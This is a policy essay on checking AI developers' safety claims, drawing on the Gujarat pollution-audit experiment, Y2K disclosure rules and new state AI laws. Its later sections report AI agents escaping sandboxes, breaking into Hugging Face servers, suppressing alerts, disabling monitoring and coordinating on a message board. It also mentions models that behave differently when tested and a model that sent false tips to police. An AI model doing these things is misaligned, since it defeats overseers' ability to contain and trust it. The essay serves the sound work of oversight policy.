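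A company can also commit to a testing schedule before it knows what results should worry it. The South Korean company Naver scored 10% overall in the SaferAI study, but 90% on how often it promised to test its models. It committed to testing them every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold.

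## Which kinds of outside checking make self-reports honest?

Even if a developer promised to make 1,000 jailbreak attempts every 90 days and publish every result, outsiders would still need someone to confirm that the results were true. That person may also have reasons to misrepresent them. When companies with weak financial controls declared those controls effective, their outside auditors usually agreed. The best evidence on how to keep checkers honest comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

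### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to hire environmental auditors. The auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

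In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 plants to it and left the other 240 under the old system.

The new system began with three changes. The researchers assigned auditors at random, so plants couldn't pick lenient auditors or dismiss strict ones. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. And to test whether auditors were reporting truthfully, staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced second measurements, called back-checks. They repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, for the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors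 whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Back-checks at plants under the old system showed that the auditors' ordinary reports were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks found levels above it. Auditors also reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without attracting attention, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Some plants were in fact much cleaner than their auditors had reported, probably because making up a reading just under the limit cost less than taking a real measurement.

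Across all pollutants, 56% of readings under the old system were within the limits, but auditors reported about 85% as compliant. False reports of compliance therefore made up 29% of readings. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

A pass from an auditor was weak evidence under the old system. Someone who knew only that 56% of readings were within the limits should have become about 66% confident in a particular reading after an auditor passed it. Under the new system, a pass justified about 92% confidence, from a starting point of about 62%. (Both results assume that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit.)

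The same audit firms reported differently under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Nine of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that, under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant.

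About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to cut pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

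The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak alone. For example, an auditor with higher pay but no back-checks could keep the extra pay and still take a bribe, and an auditor who faced back-checks but needed the plant's business would still profit from a reputation for leniency. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had its own effect, because the pollution auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But this comparison over time is less reliable than the randomised one.

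Honest reports also need someone who will act on them. In the year before the study, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. Some false reporting continued even under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found 14% in that range.

Checkers in wealthier industries have faced conflicts of interest similar to those of Gujarat's small audit firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting work there, before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. At Boeing, employees who were supposed to represent the American aviation regulator helped certify the company's own aircraft. In internal surveys, 39% of them reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared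 the consequences of raising safety concerns. Boeing had certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX itself before two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they are weak evidence of how often such conflicts lead to disaster.

### The accountants' reports on Y2K

American stockbrokers nearly had to get a full outside opinion on their Y2K claims. In March 1998 the SEC proposed that larger brokers and dealers make five statements about their preparations: whether they had written plans for repairs and tests, whether their boards had approved the plans, whether the plans covered all their operations, whether they had assigned staff to the work, and whether tests showed that the repairs had worked. An independent accountant would then attest that each firm had a reasonable basis for its statements.

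Most of the firms and trade bodies that commented on the proposal objected to this attestation. According to the SEC's *Reports to be Made by Certain Brokers and Dealers* (1998), the accountants' own professional body, the AICPA, argued that no established criteria existed for judging Y2K repairs, so two accountants could examine the same firm differently and reach different verdicts. The AICPA also worried that uninformed readers would rely too heavily on an accountant's signature. Other commenters doubted that accountants knew enough about computers to judge the work.

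In July 1998 the SEC required the firms to file reports but postponed a decision on the accountants. About 6,000 firms had to fill in a tick-box form, and the larger ones had to add a written account of their progress. Firms also had to disclose "material" problems they had found in testing and not yet fixed, but each firm decided for itself which problems were material.

The SEC then settled for a narrower check that the AICPA had suggested. Accountants would follow a fixed list of procedures covering a firm's plan, its repairs, its tests of completed repairs and its monitoring of the project, and would report what they found without giving an opinion. The sample report that the SEC reproduced in its final rule states that the procedures give no assurance that the firm is ready for 2000 or that its plans will succeed. The accountant in the sample also declines to say whether the procedures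 are sufficient for their purpose.

This was a process check, which verifies that an organisation followed the right steps but doesn't test whether the system works. It could expose a firm that claimed to have tested its repairs but had no record of the tests. That would have been useful at the Commerce Department, where staff had declared systems compliant with little evidence of testing. A fixed list of steps also made firms easier to compare. But an accountant could complete every step at a firm whose repaired software would fail on 1 January, because the firm had tested it badly or a trading partner sent faulty data.

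Each firm also hired its own accountant, whereas the FDA assessed medical device makers' sites itself. SEC examiners looked at brokers' Y2K preparations as well, but the rule didn't provide for random second checks of the accountants' work, so it offered no way to measure how often their reports were wrong.

The SEC fined firms that failed to file their forms. Such fines give firms a reason to file, but a firm can avoid them by filing an inaccurate form.

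The SEC estimated that the accountants' reports would cost about $27,000 per firm, or $66 million for 2,450 firms, but it could not quantify the benefits. It published the reports despite the AICPA's worry that readers would rely on them too heavily, reasoning that a broker who read a worrying report about a trading partner could demand more information or stop doing business with it. That is a sensible use for a process check, because a bad result is a good reason to ask questions, even though a good result leaves most of the important questions unanswered.

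### Who tests AI models from outside

The best-known private evaluators of AI models are METR and Apollo Research, which focuses on whether models deceive people. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. Their relationship with developers is more like Gujarat's old system than its new one.

Much of what outsiders know about this relationship comes from *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. The auditing organisation AVERI led the paper, and staff of METR, Apollo and many other groups contributed. Some of these organisations would gain from a growing market for audits, so their recommendations call for caution, but they also know the working conditions at first hand.

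Developers choose whether to invite outside evaluators and which ones. The two sides usually negotiate a confidential contract that sets out what the evaluator may examine and publish. Private evaluators rely on both philanthropy and payments from developers. The government institutes have public funding, but they too depend largely on developers' consent for access to unreleased models.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still be reluctant to offend it. If the evaluator publishes a damaging finding, the developer can leave it out of the next round of tests, just as a plant in Gujarat could replace a strict auditor. Nobody has measured how much this affects evaluators' reports. In Gujarat, researchers could measure the bias in auditors' reports only because they had back-checks to compare them with.

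Most outside evaluators can only send questions to a model and read its answers, as a customer would. They seldom get access more than a few weeks before release, and they often have only days to test. Developers sometimes limit the number of questions. They also sometimes update the model during testing or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, so an evaluator may not know exactly which model it tested.

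A few evaluators have had more access. By January 2026, METR and Apollo had between them been given models' written reasoning, model versions that refused less often, some internal documents and one staff interview. METR got deeper access later that year, when it investigated the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But a developer has a stronger motive to give outsiders access after a public failure than before one.

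How much the public learns about outside testing also varies. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing in its reports without naming the testers, so readers can't ask them what they found or were allowed to examine. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models was more informative, because METR read an unredacted version of a relevant document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. This kind of review lets a developer keep details secret without asking readers to trust its reasons for doing so.

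Outside testing by the British and American institutes has improved some products by finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. But this doesn't establish that outside testing makes developers' public claims more honest. A company has much more reason to welcome a tester who finds a fault it can quietly repair than one who contradicts its announcement.

Evaluators also spend more time measuring what models can do than checking what companies have said. *Frontier AI Auditing* attributes this partly to the companies, whose claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. Better checking and more precise disclosure therefore depend on each other.

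| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Y2K accountants' reports | AI evaluations, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The broker | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The broker | Developers, philanthropists or governments |
| What does the checker examine? | Pollution | Pollution | Plans, repairs and tests | Mostly the model's behaviour |
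| Does anyone check the checker? | Rarely | Yes, for 20% of readings | Not under the rule | Not routinely |
| Who sees the findings? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The public | Depends on the contract |

### Levels of assurance

The AICPA feared that readers would mistake a narrow check for a broad one. To prevent this, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers would know how deeply an auditor had looked and what the auditor had accepted without verifying.

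| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, some internal information | Most of the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, interviews with staff | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
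| 3, high | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Very little beyond the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first Level 1 audits. It recommends Level 1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier, with Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It estimated that Level 2 would become practical by mid-2026, and that Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

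The levels reflect the difference between a company that is mistaken and one that is lying. A Level 1 auditor might discover that a model can write working attack software when the developer believed it couldn't. A Level 2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and might find that it had published only the favourable results. But a developer that hid a whole training run could pass both audits. Auditors would have a good chance of finding the hidden run only at Level 3, where they could account for the use of the company's chips.

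An audit can also assess a model accurately but misjudge the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against judging a developer by its best-behaved product, because developers also run experimental models, internal tools and special versions for particular customers. Even a thorough audit of the products OpenAI was selling would have missed the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including how it allocates its computing power and who makes its safety decisions.

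Findings also go out of date. A developer may change a filter or give a model a new tool a week after the auditor leaves. The paper proposes that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. The accountants' reports on Y2K had no such provision. They described a broker's efforts as of 15 March 1999, more than nine months before the deadline.

The paper recommends that auditors, like financial auditors, draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Withholding information would then count against the company even if ordinary readers are too trusting to draw that conclusion themselves.

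The proposal is less demanding about auditors' financial independence. Someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditor only at Level 3 and above. At the lower levels, auditors would disclose their financial ties, and at Level 2 they would also avoid depending on a few clients. The paper discusses payment by insurers, by a regulator-run fund or through an industry levy, but recommends none of these because there is little evidence on how well they work.

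The Gujarat audits are a reason to make auditors financially independent of developers sooner than that. Auditors there had a far simpler job than any AI evaluator, with standard instruments and a legal limit for each pollutant, yet they misreported the results when the plants chose and paid them. A Level 2 audit depends much more on the auditor's judgement, so a biased auditor could more easily be lenient without writing anything plainly false.

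### California's move from trust to verification

California, home to several leading developers, enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published on 10 November, explains the reasoning behind the law. Developers know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then verify what the developers say. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

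The Carnegie report defends the law as a way of gathering evidence. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait too long, people may get hurt. Disclosure lets them learn more before they choose. But the argument depends on the quality of the evidence, and the state will rely more on trust than on verification until it makes two improvements that the report acknowledges are needed. California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

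The contributors to *Trust but Verify* also show how hard it is to find experts with no ties to developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write it, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Both finished their work on the report before they moved, and nothing suggests that it favours their new employers. But an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, to which Ball also contributed, recommends a waiting period for people moving between auditing and the industry in either direction.

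California has recently passed two laws on AI auditing. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version of AB 1405 that the California Senate analysed also let the public report misconduct by registered auditors through a state website.

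These laws make it easier to find an auditor, but developers may not have to hire one. A California Assembly analysis of SB 813 noted that the state had not yet enacted any requirement for independent audits. A specialist interviewed by CIO Dive called the new framework a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits.

A register also resembles the part of Gujarat's system that failed. Gujarat already certified its auditors, limited how long they could work for one plant and threatened to strike off those who lied. Auditors still invented readings, because the plants chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked their work. California's independence standards could deal with those problems, but only if they cover who assigns auditors, who pays them and who repeats their tests.

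On 18 November the California governor's office published recommendations that go further. The state, rather than companies, would set minimum safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also need verified plans for shutting down a dangerous model, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The governor cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. The proposals will not be binding until the legislature acts.

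California legislators introduced the first bills on 7 December. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that one of them, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the wider package includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary ban on self-improving AI.

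Auditors working inside a company would avoid the worst limits on today's evaluators. They could watch tests as they ran and see alerts the day they arrived, instead of reconstructing events afterwards. An auditor at OpenAI with access to security alerts might have learned of the agents' message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But people who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their view of the risks. The Boeing employees who represented the regulator were an extreme case, because Boeing also paid their salaries.

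It therefore matters a great deal who would employ California's auditors, but early reports don't make this clear. Washenko describes them as third parties, while Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) refers to "state evaluators". The arrangement would have two of the main features of Gujarat's new system if the state assigned and paid the auditors and moved them between companies every year or two, but neither feature if each developer could choose its own auditor from a list.

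### Could back-checks work for AI?

The third feature, an unannounced second measurement, is harder to copy. Back-checks work well when an auditor makes many separate measurements. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one false reading is checked is 89%. If an AI evaluator writes two dishonest reports a year and a second team repeats one report in five, the chance that at least one dishonest report is repeated is only 36%. Repeating individual tests instead of whole reports would solve this. If each report contained ten tests and each test had a separate 20% chance of being repeated, an evaluator that falsified all 20 results would have a 99% chance of having at least one repeated.

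The second team would need the same version of the model, the same settings and the full method. Evaluators often leave these details out of published reports, and small differences in how a test is run can change the result, so two honest teams may disagree. The Gujarat scheme allowed for this noise by averaging many readings before setting an auditor's pay, and a scheme for AI would also have to average many results.

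OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. It also has a reason to hold back, because the other company will test its models in return. An evaluator that doesn't sell models would have less reason to hold back.

There may be too few such evaluators to run a scheme like Gujarat's, where dozens of audit firms worked and random assignment could break the link between an auditor and a plant. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the organisations specialising in the safety of frontier AI employ a few hundred people in total. At the start of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo had 15 to 20. If a Level 2 audit took 20 people six months, auditing the twelve companies with published frameworks once a year would require 120 person-years,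 or 40% of a workforce of 300. Specialists in one danger also can't easily replace specialists in another. According to the paper, auditors could probably cover most developers at the lower audit levels by recruiting from related fields, but not at the higher ones.

Even a well-run test may give false reassurance, because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

The auditors in Gujarat also had a pass mark, a legal limit of 150 milligrams of airborne particles per cubic metre. A back-checker could therefore show that an auditor had passed a plant that exceeded the limit. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. They define dangerous capabilities differently and often don't state what result would count as a failure. An evaluator that wants to please a developer can then describe a worrying result as acceptable without falsifying anything. The minimum standards that California's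 advisers want the state to set could eventually supply a pass mark, at least for the dangers that people know how to measure.

Until then, the SEC's compromise suggests that outsiders can usefully verify specific facts. The accountants couldn't agree on what made a broker ready for 2000, but they could agree on a list of things to check. An AI auditor could likewise confirm how many jailbreak attempts a developer made, how many succeeded, which safeguards were on, and whether the people who approved the release received the results. Readers could then trust those numbers even if they disagreed about whether the model was safe enough.

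## Does legal liability make readiness claims more honest?

An auditor can discover that a developer's published figure is false, but this changes little if the developer loses nothing as a result. Legal penalties give companies a reason to avoid false claims, but they can also discourage honest disclosure, because a company that admits a problem gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. For example, among companies that corrected their accounts, those that had already admitted weak financial controls faced more class actions than those that had not.

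Suppose a company finds a serious flaw in its safeguards. If it discloses the flaw, it expects lawsuits and lost sales to cost $20 million. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the flaw comes to light anyway and the company loses $50 million. Silence costs $5 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will keep quiet. Lawmakers could make disclosure the less expensive choice by raising the cost of being caught above $200 million, or the chance of being caught above 40%. They could also protect companies that disclose flaws, as Congress chose to do for Y2K, provided the protection brings the cost of disclosure below $5 million.

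### The Y2K disclosure law

The U.S. Congress concluded that fear of lawsuits was discouraging companies from sharing what they knew about Year 2000 computer faults, repairs and tests. Its *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* took effect on 19 October 1998. The Act created liability shields, which limit the use of a statement in court against the organisation that made it.

One protection applied when a company labeled a written statement about its own systems or products a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". Someone who sued the company generally could not use that statement to prove that its contents were true. If a software maker disclosed that its billing program would fail in January, a customer who sued would need other evidence of the fault.

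The law also protected companies that made honest mistakes. Someone suing over a false Y2K statement had to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it was material and that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive, or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. The usual standard in civil cases is lower, requiring only that a claim be more likely true than not. A company that repeated a supplier's assurance was not liable for an honest error if it said that it had not verified the assurance or that the information came from the supplier. This condition also helped readers, who could see that the assurance was unverified or secondhand.

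Federal agencies could also send special Y2K questionnaires. Unless the respondent consented, an agency could not release the answers and nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit. This made it safer to answer frankly but also kept the answers from the public.

Congress limited these protections. Regulators could still take enforcement action. Investors could still sue under the securities laws over statements in SEC filings, and consumers could sue over Y2K claims in advertisements for products they had bought. Courts could also admit a disclosure as evidence if a company had used it in bad faith or to commit fraud.

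The law did not require anyone to disclose anything or to verify a statement before it qualified for protection. In the earlier example, 150 unready firms lied about their readiness and 300 were sincerely mistaken. The law would have protected most of the mistaken firms. It would also have made the liars harder to sue, because a customer would have needed strong evidence of what a firm knew, and the firm would have held most of that evidence.

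There is little evidence that the law improved disclosure. Early in 1999 the Senate's Y2K committee still listed fear of lawsuits among the main reasons companies gave for saying so little, although they had had only a few months to adjust to the new protection. The clearest measured improvement came before the law, when annual reports that mentioned Y2K jumped after the SEC's staff issued guidance. The law's protections did not cover those filings in securities lawsuits anyway. Pressure from a regulator therefore seems to have led companies to mention the problem even though they had no immunity.

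### Sworn answers from nuclear plants

Operators of nuclear power plants had less choice about what to disclose. In May 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told all American operators, in *Generic Letter 98-01*, to answer questions about Y2K in writing and under oath. They had to confirm that they had a repair programme. By 1 July 1999 they had to report either that each plant was ready or what work remained and when they would finish it. The NRC also audited the programmes at 12 plants.

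In January 1999 the NRC gave operators the option of giving a broader answer. The original question covered systems subject to a plant's licence and the NRC's rules. The broader answer also covered other systems the plant needed to keep generating electricity, which mattered to the public but were largely outside the NRC's authority. By then the new disclosure law protected operators that gave the broader answer from some private lawsuits, but the NRC could still punish them.

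By July 1999 the operators of all 103 plants had reported that no remaining Y2K problem could directly affect safety systems. They declared 68 plants fully ready and said the other 35 still needed work on less critical equipment. These admissions of unfinished work make the claims of full readiness more informative, because they show that operators did not automatically declare an unready plant ready.

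It is hard to know how much the oath contributed, because operators also knew that the NRC might audit them and that its inspectors worked at their plants. Operators also had little to lose by admitting to unfinished work on less critical equipment, whereas admitting to a faulty safety system might have forced them to shut the plant down. Still, the NRC obtained an answer about every plant and checked some of those answers, while the disclosure law required neither.

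### When companies report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried another way of rewarding candour. Since 1995 it has waived or reduced the punitive part of the fine for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. It can still recover the money a company saved by breaking the rules.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to self-regulate between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

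The finding about threats concerns why a company makes a commitment, so it does not contradict the case for penalties. A plant that promises to reform because a regulator is about to punish it may do only enough to end the threat. Close inspection, by contrast, lets the regulator find out later whether the plant kept its promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on companies' own motives to comply but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

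In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that reported their own violations went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement away from these companies, and the results suggested that this leniency was justified. Responsible Care, which at first had no outside checks, produced no such improvement.

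These results may not carry over fully to AI. Companies choose whether to report their own violations, so the ones that do may already have been planning to improve. Factories also have legal emission limits and experienced inspectors, and AI developers mostly have neither. But the studies suggest that a regulator can be lenient towards companies that report their own failures, as long as it keeps looking for failures they don't report.

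### What the AI laws penalise

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or risk a fine. Previously, a developer that broke a safety promise faced little more than criticism.

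SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a manager declared a system ready without testing it, as many Pentagon managers did before 2000, a court could find the claim unreasonable even if the manager believed it.

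The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the ban, because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A false statement about a lesser danger, such as a model sending false tips to the police, would probably fall outside the ban unless it also misrepresented how the company followed its framework.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It says the state has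 to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. California has created penalties without the close inspection that, in Short and Toffel's study, made plants keep their commitments.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), brought it into line with many of California's provisions. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. New York also has an office to oversee developers, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes.

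The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, has the same maximum fines and adds an annual audit. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists misleading statements, missed audits and breaches of a company's own framework among the failures that can lead to a fine. Developers must publish a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of the report. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), however, developers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under their old system. The audit also tests compliance, so a company with undemanding commitments should pass easily.

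In the European Union, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks its obligations under the act, or that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules mainly cover what a company does and what it tells the regulator, so a misleading blog post would not by itself lead to such a fine.

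| | False or misleading safety claims | Broken commitments | Maximum fine | Compulsory outside audit | Penalties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Banned, unless in good faith and reasonable | A breach of the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | No | January 2026 |
| New York | Banned | Broadly as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | No | January 2027 |
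| Illinois | Banned | A breach of the company's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly, from 2028 | January 2027 |
| European Union | Misleading answers to the Commission | A breach of the AI Act, not of the code as such | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No general requirement | August 2026 |

It is too early to judge how well these laws work because two of the three state laws do not yet apply. Developers have been fairly supportive. Anthropic backed SB 53, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the states' common approach as the basis for a national standard. Companies might support such laws because they cost little, or because they bind less careful competitors to the same rules. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

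### Protecting employees who speak up

Penalties work only if someone discovers the false claim, and employees are often best placed to do so. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This high standard of proof, which protected companies in Y2K lawsuits, here favours the employee.

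Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation. Directors and senior officers must see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. At OpenAI, senior leaders might have learned of the agents' message board through such a channel before the July outage, but only if someone had recognised the danger and reported it.

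SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who noticed a false claim would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protection, which leaves a significant gap because outside companies can build the environments where developers test their models, as Irregular did for Anthropic.

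SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but it does not give the same protection to those who go to a newspaper. It also pays no reward, whereas the federal law under which MORSECORP's head of security sued gives successful whistleblowers a share of the money recovered. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) also describes confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections in the Illinois law. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks.

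Developers' own reports to California are mostly confidential too. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality makes it easier to report bad news, as it did with the Y2K questionnaires. But SB 53, unlike the Y2K law, does not bar the state from using a report in court.

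SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out much of what went wrong in 2026. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer whose agents broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody could therefore argue that it had no duty to report the break-in. An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents, but legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

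### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and the company's statements about safety. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. These older laws are broader because neither requires a catastrophic risk.

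Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI disputes the complaint's overall account.

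*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed similar break-ins, which supports his point about other developers but doesn't make OpenAI's earlier statements any more accurate.

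The main dispute over honesty may be about how readers reasonably understood those statements. OpenAI's published description of its sandboxes was literally true, but under California's unfair competition law a true statement can still be deceptive if it is likely to mislead people. Bonta would have a stronger case if OpenAI's staff already knew how weak the restrictions were when the company published its assurances than if they found out later.

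During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard of at most about a third of them. The figures may not be comparable, because many of the 80 could have been minor and OpenAI might still have been investigating some. Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material.

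The lawsuit also shows the danger of punishing candour. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cited OpenAI research that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A company that had never looked for these problems, or never published them, would have given him less to quote. A liability shield like the Y2K law's would not have helped OpenAI, because that shield did not apply to government enforcement.

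The public nuisance claim adds to this danger because it is based on what OpenAI did, whether or not the company described it honestly. Society has good reason to hold companies liable for dangerous conduct, but if disclosure makes a lawsuit much more likely, a developer with the same failures may choose not to disclose them. A court could reduce this effect by lowering the penalty for developers that disclose their failures promptly and completely, as the EPA does.

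Private groups have raised similar complaints. Four days before California sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund filed its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two companies in the SpaceX group. Its examples include the false tip to the Philadelphia police, who learned about it only because Anthropic told them.

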